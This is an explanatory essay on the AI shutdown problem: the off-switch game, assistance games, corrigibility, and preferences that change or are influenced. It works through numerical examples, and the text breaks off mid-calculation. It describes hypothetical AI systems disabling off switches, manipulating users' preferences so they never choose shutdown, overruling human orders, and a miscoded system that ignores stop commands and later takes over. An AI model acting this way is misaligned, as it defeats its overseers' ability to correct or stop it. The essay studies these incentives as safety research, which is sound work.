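# Incentives to resist shutdown under uncertain and changing human preferences

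## Background: shutdown, and three ways a preference can be unsettled

The shutdown problem in AI safety is how to design an artificial agent that pursues its goals competently and still lets people switch it off. Simple software hardly poses this problem, because a programmer can add a stop button and the program will stop. The problem arises with systems that plan, because their plans can take into account the switch and the person who might press it. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing mentioned "turning off the power at strategic moments" as a way to keep intelligent machines subservient. Whether that would work depends on what the machine stands to gain by preventing it.

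One proposed remedy is to build the system to serve a person's preferences but leave it unsure what they are. The system can then learn about her preferences from her decision to switch it off. This argument treats her preferences as fixed, but people's preferences change, and an assistant that talks with someone every day may help change them.

### Expected utility and the coffee argument

Much of the theory describes an AI system as an agent that maximises expected utility. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, and a higher number means a more preferred outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of these numbers over everything the act might lead to, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

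$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 whether or not it rains, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry without the umbrella is worth 10. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking it is better. The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. If the values are 4, 2 and 8 instead, the outcomes are ranked the same way, but leaving the umbrella is better, with an expected utility of 4.4 compared with 4 for taking it.

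Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver a cup of coffee, worth 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and there is a one in ten chance that its owner will switch it off on the way. Its expected utility is 9 if it leaves the switch alone and 10 if it can disable the switch without losing any utility. The robot therefore has an incentive to disable the switch, even though its utility function places no value on survival. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of this point, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", against the view that a machine would resist shutdown only if someone had programmed it to preserve itself.

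Coffee is only an example, since an agent can better achieve almost any goal if it keeps running. Researchers call subgoals like this "instrumentally convergent" because they are useful for a wide range of final goals.

### Decisions over many steps

Fetching coffee takes more than one decision. The standard model for a sequence of decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which has these parts:

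- states, the situations the world can be in (the robot is in the kitchen, the cup is empty)
- actions, the things the agent can do in a state
- transitions, the probability of each next state given the present state and the action
- a reward function, which gives a number to each step
- a horizon, the number of steps that count

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Write $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, counting from 0. The best policy is the one with the highest expected sum of rewards up to the horizon $H$:

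$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{H-1}\right]$$

Being switched off is a terminal state, meaning that no action lets the agent leave it. How much this matters depends on the agent's horizon. An agent whose horizon ends with the current step loses nothing by being off in the next.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) used MDPs to make "almost any goal" precise. It held the environment fixed and examined which reward functions make a given action optimal. The proof works by swapping the rewards of two states. If a reward function makes it optimal to enter the off state and stay there, swapping the reward of "off" with that of another state in which the agent could remain produces a reward function that favours staying on, at least for an agent that gives the far future nearly full weight. If staying on leads to many such states, each reward function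 that favours shutdown has many counterparts that favour staying on. In environments with this kind of symmetry, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

"Most" here means most mathematically possible reward functions, not most of those that engineers would choose or training would produce. The theorems also concern optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues leave extending them to learned policies to later work.

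A philosophical objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) goes further by separating the claim that something would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money helps with most of what people want, but most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about fairness, the law and other people's welfare. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) applies this distinction to shutdown. Self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals but conflict with the rest, especially if they include respect for human preferences.

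The objection is sound as far as it goes. The coffee argument establishes a reason to avoid shutdown, but other reasons can outweigh it. Whether they do depends on what else is in the robot's objective. A robot that cares about coffee and a little about its owner's wishes may or may not leave the switch alone, depending on how strong each reason is.

### Corrigibility, and two ways of resisting

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out what people would want from a system that does not resist. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, and they list four requirements:

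1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least reports the damage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even while it modifies itself or builds further systems.

The ban on manipulation is a separate requirement from accepting shutdown. A system that would stop whenever someone pressed the button could still talk its programmers out of ever pressing it, without disobeying them.

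*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives an example closer to present products, a highly capable future chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends with it. When the user tells it to stop, it might open a new window and carry on. It might also steer the conversation so that she never tells it to stop. Control over the chatbot therefore requires both that it follow the user's instructions fully and that it not inappropriately influence her decision to disengage.

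A system can resist shutdown in two ways. It can make the switch ineffective by disabling it, ignoring it or copying itself elsewhere, or it can make the person not want to use the switch. It can do the latter by deceiving her about what it is doing, or by changing her preferences, which works even when all her beliefs are true.

The model that Soares and colleagues analyse does not distinguish between blocking the switch and changing whether the person wants to use it. In their example of manipulation, the agent gives up some utility to make the programmers less likely to press the button, and the algebra is the same whether it lies to them or bars the door. The difference matters once the system's objective is to satisfy the person's own preferences. Blocking the switch overrides her preference, but if the system changes that preference instead, nothing has gone wrong by her new one.

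Soares and colleagues reject the idea of preventing manipulation by penalizing it, because the agent would still have a reason to influence its programmers, and the penalty would only give it a reason to search for kinds of influence that the written definition of deception doesn't cover. Others narrow the problem instead. Thorstad puts non-deception outside the scope of the shutdown problem proper, but the narrower problem still requires that agents not try to prevent shutdown requests, so it still includes much of the manipulation question.

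### The assistance game

The coffee robot's objective was to get coffee, whereas the machine's objective in an assistance game is to satisfy the person's preferences, whatever they turn out to be. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model under that name, often shortened to CIRL. It is a decision process with two players, a human and a robot, who receive the same payoff. The game starts with a random draw of a state of the world and a parameter θ, which fixes the human's reward function. The human sees θ, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. At every step, both players act, see each other's actions, and receive the reward determined by θ. The robot can satisfy the human's tastes without adopting them. For example, it can learn that she likes coffee in the morning and bring her some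 without wanting any itself.

Their office-supplies example shows the role of evidence. Let θ, between 0 and 1, measure how much the human cares about paperclips relative to staples, so that $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples are worth $θp + (1-θ)q$. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The mixed batch is worth 50 for any θ, while 90 paperclips are worth 90θ, which is better only when θ is above 5/9. A robot whose average estimate of θ is one half should make the mixed batch. But the human moves first, and she can make two items. Two paperclips are worth very little in themselves, but they give the robot grounds to raise its estimate of θ. If θ is really 1 and the robot switches to paperclips, its output is worth 40 more than the mixed batch would have been.

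Pressing an off switch can be evidence of the same sort. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot unsure whether its plan is good for a rational human never does worse by letting her decide. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) cautions that this result assumes a system already trying to optimise the human's utility, and that nobody has a general method for building one.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of the assistance game. It attaches a shutdown instruction to every act and adds a variable for the human's willingness, or command, to shut the robot down. Willingness and command can differ, since a person may want the system off and never ask, or ask by mistake. The system can observe a request but has to infer what the person wants.

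Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define θ as a "static" parameter of the game, which matters a great deal for what follows. The world and the robot's beliefs about θ may change at every step, but θ keeps the value it was randomly assigned at the start.

### Alice and her assistant

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give an everyday case that does not fit this assumption. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget those instructions and order her fast food. Her new request could have more than one explanation.

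Alice's preference may not have changed. She may always have wanted a mostly healthy diet with occasional exceptions, and her original instruction made it sound stricter than it was. In that case, her preference is *uncertain*, meaning that it is fixed but the assistant doesn't fully know it. Her new request is evidence about that fixed preference, and so is her reaching for the off switch if the assistant refuses. The assistance game describes this case.

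Alice's preference could also be *changing*. Suppose she meant what she said in January, but by June she cares less about her health and more about her dinner, and the assistant did nothing to cause the change. The assistant could know both preferences and still not know what to do, because they conflict and more evidence about Alice would not settle which should prevail. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) raises the same question about any person H, asking whether the machine should help the H of 2022, the H of 2035, or some average over time.

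In the remaining story, the assistant causes Alice's preference to change. Carroll and colleagues suppose that it was trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and learned during training that soothing her worries about health works better than nagging her about vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though the Alice who gave the first instruction might be horrified. Alice's later preference is *influenced*, meaning roughly that it differs from what it would have been if the assistant had done nothing.

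Influence on a preference is separate from change over time. If Alice would have drifted towards fast food on her own, but the assistant's daily reminders prevented it, then the assistant influenced her preference even though it never changed. Influence can also be welcome, as it is here, because Alice asked for help keeping her resolution.

Suppose that Alice, while worried about her health, values another month with the assistant at −2. She would switch it off, which is worth 0. Once soothed, she values the same month at 5 and keeps it on. If the assistant's objective scores the month by Alice's preference at the end, soothing her is worth 5 and leaving her alone is worth 0. Uncertainty does not obviously help here, because the assistant has an incentive to soothe her whether it knows these values exactly or only roughly, so long as it expects the relaxed Alice to be easier to please. The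 switch works throughout and Alice is free to press it, but once soothed she no longer wants to.

The gain disappears if the month is scored by the preference Alice started with, so the result depends on which of her preferences the objective refers to. Russell, who regards uncertainty about objectives as crucial to making AI controllable, lists among the approach's open problems the possibility that a machine will gradually change a person's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. Soares and colleagues doubted from the start that uncertainty would be enough. They describe an agent built to maximise people's internal satisfaction but unsure what produces it. The agent would have a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist attempts to stop it drugging people. The fault in that example is a badly specified objective rather than changing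 preferences, but in both cases the agent can still learn about the wrong thing, however uncertain it is.

The question is whether uncertainty about a person's preferences removes both the incentive to defeat the switch and the incentive to make her not want to use it.

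## Why uncertainty about a fixed preference gives a reason to allow shutdown

If a person's preference stays fixed, a robot's uncertainty about it can remove the robot's incentive to disable its off switch. This argument comes from the off-switch game, a model with one human, one robot and one decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept the model as simple as they could, but meant it to represent larger cases. At the extreme, the human could represent the human race and the robot could represent all AI systems.

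### Three moves and their payoffs

The robot has a plan. Carrying it out is worth $U$ to the human, and $U$ may be positive or negative. She knows $U$, but she cannot write down her whole utility function correctly and hand it over, so the robot has only a probability distribution over $U$. (It may also be unsure for a more ordinary reason. Even a robot that knew her tastes exactly could lack some fact about the world that makes the plan a disaster.) The robot moves first and has three options:

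- act, which means carrying out the plan without giving her a chance to stop it, for instance by disabling the switch
- switch itself off
- defer, which means telling her the plan and waiting, after which she either lets it go ahead or switches the robot off

As in any assistance game, both players receive the human's payoff. Being off counts as 0.

| Robot's move | If she would press the switch | If she would let the plan go ahead |
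|---|---|---|
| Act | $U$ | $U$ |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 0 | $U$ |

Write $\pi(U)$ for the chance that she lets a plan worth $U$ go ahead. Deferring then has an expected value of $\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]$. If the robot doesn't defer, the best it can do is the better of acting, worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$ on average, and switching itself off, worth 0. The incentive to defer is the difference:

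$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

Deferring to the human is the robot's best move when $\Delta$ is positive, but when $\Delta$ is negative, the robot produces more utility for her by taking the decision away from her.

### The proof for a rational human

Suppose the human is rational, meaning she lets the plan go ahead if $U$ is at least 0 and presses the switch otherwise. The first theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then follows in a few steps.

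1. If the robot defers and the plan is good, she allows it and the payoff is $U$. If the plan is bad, she presses the switch and the payoff is 0. Either way the payoff is the larger of $U$ and 0, so deferring is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$.
2. The larger of $U$ and 0 is never less than $U$. Deferring is therefore at least as good as acting.
3. It is never less than 0 either, so deferring is at least as good as switching itself off.
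4. Since deferring is at least as good as both alternatives, $\Delta$ cannot be negative.
5. Now suppose the robot gives some probability to the plan being bad and some to its being good. Deferring beats acting whenever the plan is bad, and it never does worse. It beats switching off whenever the plan is good, and again never does worse. So $\Delta$ is strictly positive.

The same steps give the size of the incentive:

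$$\Delta = \min\big\{\Pr(U<0)\,\mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0],\;\; \Pr(U>0)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\big\}$$

The first quantity is the loss the human prevents by stopping bad plans, which is how much better deferring is than acting. The second is the benefit she preserves by allowing good plans, which is how much better deferring is than switching off. The robot's incentive to defer is the smaller of the two, because the robot is comparing deference with its best alternative.

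### Booking a hotel

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from Russell's book *Human Compatible*. An AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user but does not know how much she would like it. The assistant considers the booking's value to her equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60.

The hotel's average value to her is 10, so if the assistant can only book or do nothing, it should book. But it can also propose the hotel and wait. There is a 60% chance that the hotel is worth more than 0 to her, in which case she approves and its average value is 30. There is a 40% chance that she refuses, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18. This is 8 more than booking at once, because her refusal prevents a 40% chance of an average loss of 20.

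Changing the range shows what the gain depends on.

| Possible values of the hotel | Book at once | Ask first | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −15 to 35 | 10 | 12.25 | 2.25 |
| −20 to 80 | 30 | 32 | 2 |
| 5 to 15 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In the second row, the assistant has the same average estimate as in the first but is less uncertain, so the gain is smaller. In the third, it is as uncertain as in the first but more optimistic, and the gain is again smaller than in the first, though an assistant that is 80% confident still does better by asking. In the last row, it is certain that she would like the hotel, so asking makes no difference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern when the robot's distribution is a bell curve. The incentive rises with the spread and falls as the average moves away from zero in either direction.

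A robot can thus be almost sure that its plan is good and still have a reason to leave its off switch alone. But that reason may be so weak that it is easily outweighed if any of the assumptions fail.

### Free information never lowers expected utility

The hotel calculation is closely related to an older theorem, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. It concerns an agent that must choose an act and can first make an observation at no cost. Let $e$ stand for a possible result of the observation and $EU(A \mid e)$ for the expected utility of act $A$ once the agent has learned $e$. The values of choosing now and of looking first are

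$$\text{choose now: } \max_A \sum_e \Pr(e)\,EU(A \mid e) \qquad\quad \text{look first: } \sum_e \Pr(e)\,\max_A EU(A \mid e)$$

An agent that looks before choosing can pick the best act for each possible result, instead of one act for all of them. Looking first therefore never has a lower expected value than choosing now, and it has a higher one if some result would change the agent's choice. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* gives this proof and traces the idea to two manuscript pages that the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

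Ahmed and Salow explain the inequality in *Don't Look Now* with an analogy to taxes. Suppose a government wants to maximise its citizens' total net income and can either impose one tax regime nationwide or give each state the regime that works best there. The tailored regime does at least as well as the uniform one in every state, so it does at least as well in total. The states correspond to possible results of the observation, and the regimes to the acts.

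In the off-switch game, the robot observes the human's decision and learns from it whether $U$ is positive or negative. If she is rational and knows $U$, obeying her is the best response to that information. Deferring to her is then worth exactly as much as observing her decision and choosing afterwards, though the two values can differ if her decisions can mislead.

The theorem also shows why uncertainty alone is not enough. If an agent can never learn more about its objective, it can replace its distribution over objectives with the average and behave exactly as before. An assistant with no way of asking would treat the hotel as if it were certainly worth 10. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, points out that this replacement is no longer valid if more evidence about the true objective may arrive. To have a reason to allow shutdown, the robot therefore needs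 both uncertainty about the objective and a source of evidence about it, which in the off-switch game is the person who can switch it off.

### Why lightning is different

A robot gains nothing by deferring to a shutdown decision that is unrelated to $U$. Suppose a random device replaces the human and lets the plan go ahead with a fixed probability $p$, regardless of $U$. Leaving the decision to the device is worth $p\,\mathbb{E}[U]$, which lies between 0 and $\mathbb{E}[U]$. This value can never exceed the larger of those two, though it can equal it in special cases, such as $p = 1$ when $\mathbb{E}[U] > 0$.

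If a random device approves the hotel 60% of the time, consulting it is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is 4 less than booking at once. The user also approves 60% of the time, but asking her is worth 18, because the hotels she approves are the good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random shutdown to a lightning strike, which a robot with a useful job should protect itself from.

If a robot's designers model the human as an ordinary part of the environment that presses the switch at a certain rate, the robot will see no more value in her decision than in a lightning strike that triggers the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this case to the earlier results of Soares and colleagues, in which an agent could at best be indifferent between disabling its switch and turning itself off. In the off-switch game, the robot has a positive incentive to allow shutdown because the human's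 decision depends on what the robot's plan is worth to her.

### A human who makes mistakes

People also press switches for bad reasons and fail to press them when they should. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible, because even if something were wrong with the car's driving, a toddler could hardly tell what it was or know what to do about it. The problem is the child's limited reasoning, so the example doesn't justify denying the switch to an adult with a physical disability.

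To cover such cases they consider a "noisily rational" human, who is most likely to get things wrong when little is at stake:

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how error-prone she is. If $\beta$ is close to 0, she is rational, and if it is very large, her choice is close to a coin toss. With $\beta = 10$, she has about a 73% chance of allowing a plan worth 10 and a more than 99% chance of allowing one worth 60.

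Suppose the robot's distribution over $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The second theorem then states that

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

where $\pi'(U)$ is the slope of $\pi$ and $C$ is the event that she corrects the robot, meaning that she overrules what it would have done on its best guess.

The proof uses a property of the normal distribution: $\mathbb{E}[U f(U)] = \mu\,\mathbb{E}[f(U)] + \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[f'(U)]$ for any smooth function $f$ that does not grow too fast. Setting $f = \pi$ shows that deferring is worth $\mu\,\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)] + \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]$. If $\mu$ is positive, the robot's best alternative is to act, which is worth $\mu$, and a correction means that she presses the switch. If $\mu$ is negative, the best alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0, and a correction means that she lets the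 plan go ahead. In both cases, subtracting the value of the best alternative leaves $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]$ minus $|\mu|$ times the probability of a correction.

The parts of the formula have these meanings:

- $\sigma^2$ measures how unsure the robot is about the value of its plan.
- $\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]$ measures how closely her decisions follow that value. It is high if a slightly better plan is noticeably more likely to get her approval, and low if she decides almost at random or if the robot can predict her answer almost perfectly.
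- $|\mu|$ is how far the robot's best guess favours one option over the other.
- $\Pr(C)$ is how often she will overrule that guess.

The product $|\mu|\Pr(C)$ is what the robot would expect to lose by deferring if the human's corrections were unrelated to the plan's value. The other term is what it expects to gain because her corrections depend on that value, and it is zero if they do not. If the robot has no leaning either way, so that $\mu = 0$, it expects to lose nothing by deferring, and deferring is optimal however error-prone she is.

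If the car has $\mu = 10$ and $\sigma = 30$ and faces an adult with $\beta = 10$, the first term is about 9.9 and the second about 3.9, so the incentive to defer is about 6. With a perfectly rational adult, it would be about 7.6. If the car is instead fairly sure that driving on is right, with $\mu = 40$ and $\sigma = 5$, and faces a toddler with $\beta = 100$, the first term is about 0.06 and the second about 16. The incentive is then about −16, so the car should not let the child switch it off.

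In the extreme case, the robot is certain of $U$. It is willing to defer to a perfectly rational human, since she will do what it would have done anyway. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that deferring is no longer optimal if there is any chance that she will choose wrongly. Refusing to defer is a plausible response to a toddler, but a robot that is certain and mistaken would treat a competent adult the same way.

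### Other beliefs and other kinds of error

Bell curves and this particular pattern of error make the algebra easier, but neither is especially realistic. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allowed the robot any distribution over $U$ and reduced its choice to five numbers: the probability $p$ that the plan is good, the average value $g$ of a good plan, the average loss $l$ from a bad one, and the chances $r_g$ and $r_b$ that the human decides correctly in each case. Deferring is then better than acting when

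$$(1-p)\,r_b\,l \;>\; p\,(1-r_g)\,g$$

The left side is the harm she prevents by stopping bad plans, and the right side is the benefit she loses by stopping good ones. If the hotel guest decides correctly 90% of the time, she prevents an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.9 × 20 = 7.2 and gives up an expected gain of 0.6 × 0.1 × 30 = 1.8. Asking her is therefore worth 5.4 more than booking at once, compared with 8 if she made no mistakes.

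Wängberg and colleagues present this as a complete account for any kind of human error, which is slightly too strong. Their proof multiplies the chance of a correct decision by the average value of all good plans, which is exact only if the human is as likely to misjudge an excellent plan as a barely acceptable one. A noisily rational human makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake, so the five numbers give too low a value for deferring to her.

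Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a human who errs as maximising the opposite of her own utility. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* criticises this as unrealistic and instead models a human who sometimes cannot tell two similar options apart. In its version of the game, the robot first estimates her utility function from a record of past choices that she gives it. Deferring to her is always optimal if the robot is uncertain and she is rational, and never optimal if the robot is certain and she is fallible. If the robot is uncertain and she is fallible, whether deferring is optimal depends on the numbers, as it did for Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

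A simulation in the same work used 1,000 runs to test several ways of estimating her utility from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Robots that kept a range of estimates deferred in some of the runs, and the choice among three statistical methods made little difference.

The same analysis adds a penalty for asking. A robot that is certain then never defers, even to a perfectly rational human, because asking carries a penalty and the robot can learn nothing from the answer. An uncertain robot defers only if the expected gain covers the penalty. In the first hotel example, the assistant would stop asking if the interruption made its user worse off by more than 8. Someone who wants the robot to keep asking her should therefore avoid raising the penalty.

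### Too confident to correct, or too unsure to be useful

Since uncertainty strengthens a robot's incentive to defer, a designer might want to build in as much of it as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examine this idea using the example of a company that programs a robot for customers it has never met. The company knows from market research how much customers in general value the robot's action, and each customer will give the robot a noisy indication of her own preference. The company could make the robot more deferential by having it treat these indications as less reliable than they are.

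Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants would strengthen its incentive to defer but make it less useful. Its average value to customers is highest when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Beyond that point, each increase in the incentive to defer reduces that value, and the loss grows faster when the robot has more actions to choose from. A robot that largely ignores what its customer has indicated has little basis for deciding which of many plans to propose.

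Designers should represent the robot's uncertainty accurately, because too little makes the robot hard to correct and too much makes it ineffective. This is harder than simply adding more uncertainty, because someone has to work out how much is accurate.

### What the argument assumes

The case for deference to a rational human needs all of these premises:

1. The robot maximises the expected utility of the human, and has no other goal.
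2. It gives some probability to its plan being good for her and some to its being bad.
3. She knows what the plan is worth to her and decides accordingly. The second theorem relaxes this, but her decisions must still follow the plan's value closely enough.
4. The robot observes her decision correctly and carries it out.
5. Her decision is the only evidence about her preference that the robot can get. Otherwise, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, it might disable the switch, learn what she wants in some other way, and then decide for itself.
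6. Asking and waiting cost nothing.
7. There is only one decision, so the robot need not consider what it could do later if it stayed on.
8. Asking her, or waiting for her answer, does not change what she wants. This premise usually goes unstated.

The payoff table builds in the last premise by using the same $U$ whether the robot acts at once or asks first. Good's theorem needs a general version of this premise. Skyrms illustrates the point with a film in which the comedian Lou Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks it by lighting it, which uses it up. Ahmed and Salow likewise require that an observation not change whatever the success of the agent's acts depends on, though it may change the agent's beliefs.

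In the off-switch game, the plan's success depends on the human's preference, and the robot makes its observation by talking with her. Neth notes that proposing the hotel might change what the user wants, but sets this possibility aside to examine other premises. Suppose the hotel is worth 5 to her until the assistant asks about it in a way that makes her dislike the idea, so that it is now worth −5. She refuses, and by her original preference she is 5 worse off than if the assistant had booked without asking. The proof rules this out only by assuming that the question doesn't change her preference.

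## When an uncertain system stops deferring, even though preferences are fixed

Even if asking a person a question never changes what she wants, the case for a robot deferring to her relies on several other assumptions, few of which hold exactly for real people and machines. How much this matters depends on how far an assumption can fail before the robot has a reason to take the decision away from her, and on whether the robot would then be right to do so.

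### How reliable the human has to be

Neth changes the hotel example so that the assistant is more confident. It now thinks the booking's value to its user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. There is a 90% chance that she would like the hotel, with an average value of 45 if she does, and a 10% chance that she would dislike it, with an average value of −5 if she does. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, while asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right.

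Suppose instead that the answer is wrong with probability $e$, whether she likes the hotel or not. Asking and then obeying is worth

$$0.9(1-e)\times 45 \;-\; 0.1e\times 5 \;=\; 40.5 - 41e$$

This is more than 40 only if $e$ is below about 1.2%. In the original example, where the assistant's values ranged from −40 to 60, asking is worth 18 − 26$e$ and booking is worth 10, so asking remains better up to an error rate of about 31%. A confident assistant expects the user to prevent very little harm by refusing, and expects each mistaken refusal to deprive her of a good stay. Neth points out that, however small the error rate, an assistant that is confident enough will book without asking.

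A bad microphone that turns "yes" into "no" is easy to fix, but errors are harder to fix when they arise because people lie about what they want, deceive themselves, or answer strategically. An assistant designed to ignore these possibilities would have a false picture of human psychology and do badly at any task that involves dealing with people.

The 1.2% threshold depends on the kind of mistake. Neth's user is equally unreliable whatever is at stake. A noisily rational user, who errs less when more is at stake, can be wrong more often before asking her stops being worthwhile. If her error parameter $\beta$ is 5, she gives the wrong answer about 6% of the time, but asking her is still worth about 40.2, slightly more than booking at once. At $\beta = 10$, she is wrong about 11% of the time, and asking is worth only 39.5. Deference can therefore be worthwhile at a higher rate of human error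 than Neth's figure suggests, though not much higher when the assistant is this confident.

An assistant can refuse to ask the user without contradicting Good's theorem. The theorem says that free information never lowers expected utility, but it applies to an agent that hears the answer and then chooses freely. At an error rate of 2%, asking and obeying is worth 39.68. Asking and then choosing freely is worth 40, the same as booking at once, because the assistant would book whatever the user said. After a refusal, it would be about 84% sure that she dislikes the hotel. But a stay she dislikes is worth −5 on average and one she likes is worth 45, so booking would still have an expected value of about 2.8. The theorem gives the assistant a reason to listen to her, but no reason to give up the option of overruling her, which deferring also requires.

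### When overruling her is right

If a person's orders are unreliable, a robot that sometimes overrules her may serve her better. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this trade-off in a repeated game. In each round, the human orders the robot to take one of several actions, and the robot can obey or do something else. The robot does not know her preferences, which stay fixed, but learns about them from her orders.

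"Should Robots be Obedient?" compares a robot that always obeys a human with one that estimates her preferences from all her orders so far and does what is best by that estimate. If the estimating robot's model of her is correct, its expected payoff is never lower than the obedient robot's. The two behave identically only if she is perfectly rational. If she makes mistakes, the estimating robot gradually learns to recognise them, until it follows her orders only when they are the best ones. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can gain in the long run by overruling her, but the longer it takes to learn from her orders.

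So an assistant that stops deferring may be doing what it should. Neth accepts this if the assistant's initial beliefs are reasonable, but nobody knows how to guarantee that they are. The off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to write down a person's preferences correctly. But if the person's answers can mislead, the assistant's behaviour depends on its prior, the probabilities it gives to her possible preferences before it has any evidence. A good prior is presumably about as hard to write down as the preferences themselves. Neth applies this to one of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. An assistant that was confident in the plan and slightly doubted people's answers could go ahead without asking.

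Milli and colleagues also tested what happens when the robot's model is wrong. They described each action by a list of features that the human might care about, and gave the robot too many or too few. With irrelevant extra features, the robot was more obedient than it needed to be, but it still learned to outperform an obedient robot. With missing features, it was less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than an obedient one. For example, if a car's model omits motion sickness, the car can only interpret a passenger's order to take the slow, straight road as a mistake.

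A robot can sometimes detect that its list of features is incomplete. Milli and colleagues had the robot obey the first ten orders while checking whether it would have followed each one if that had been the only order it had ever received. With the estimation method they chose, a robot with the right features should almost always find that it would have obeyed. If it often finds that it would not have, its list is probably incomplete and it should go on obeying. In their simulations, this check reduced the damage from missing features without reducing the benefit when none were missing. They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

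### A wrong model that more evidence cannot correct

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can leave a system uncertain about a person's preferences and still unwilling to stop. The system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 if a parameter θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The two values of θ are equally likely. The person knows θ, while the system does not but can learn about it from her orders.

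There is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error. With the error, the system believes that the risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and 54 if θ is 1. Both values are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever she orders. In 5% of cases the error is present and θ is 1, and she loses 50. These cases alone lower the game's expected value by 2.5. She can never gain more than 2 in a game, so she would be better off not using the system.

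An option to shut down does not help if the system decides whether to use it. Stopping is worth 0, and the faulty system believes carrying on is worth 2 or 54, so nothing the human tells it about θ can make stopping look best. When she orders it to stop, it treats the order as a random mistake and carries on. The theorems on deference assume the system's beliefs about θ are correct given the evidence, so they do not cover this system, which interprets her orders using the wrong reward function.

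Any design can fail because of a bug, so a sign error is not a special objection to assistance games. But people need an off switch mainly when something else has gone wrong, and in Carey's example the mistake that makes the switch necessary also removes the system's reason to obey it. The check proposed by Milli and colleagues would not catch every such error. Carey describes a system that registers two of the human's actions, one good and one bad, as the same action. It therefore predicts her behaviour perfectly during the trial period, then takes over and always performs the bad one.

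A system with a hard-coded rule to stop when told does better. The human can order the safe action and then, if the system disobeys, order it to stop. She gets 1 in the 90% of cases without the error and 0 in the rest, so the expected value is 0.9. Carey therefore favours a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately from the rest of the system. The module doesn't fix the system's incentives, so a faulty system will still avoid reaching the point where the module operates if it can.

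### Agents that prefer not to ask

Good's theorem also requires the agent to maximise expected utility and to be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth argues that future AI systems may meet neither condition.

Some decision theories give extra weight to bad outcomes, as many people do. One version starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability, instead of by the probability itself. Suppose an assistant using this rule has a plan with a 20% chance of being worth 20 and an 80% chance of being worth −10, and its user's answers are right 90% of the time. The plan then turns out well with her approval 18% of the time and badly with her approval 8% of the time. Otherwise, she refuses it. By ordinary expected utility, asking is worth 0.18 × 20 − 0.08 × 10 = 2.8. By the risk-averse rule it is worth

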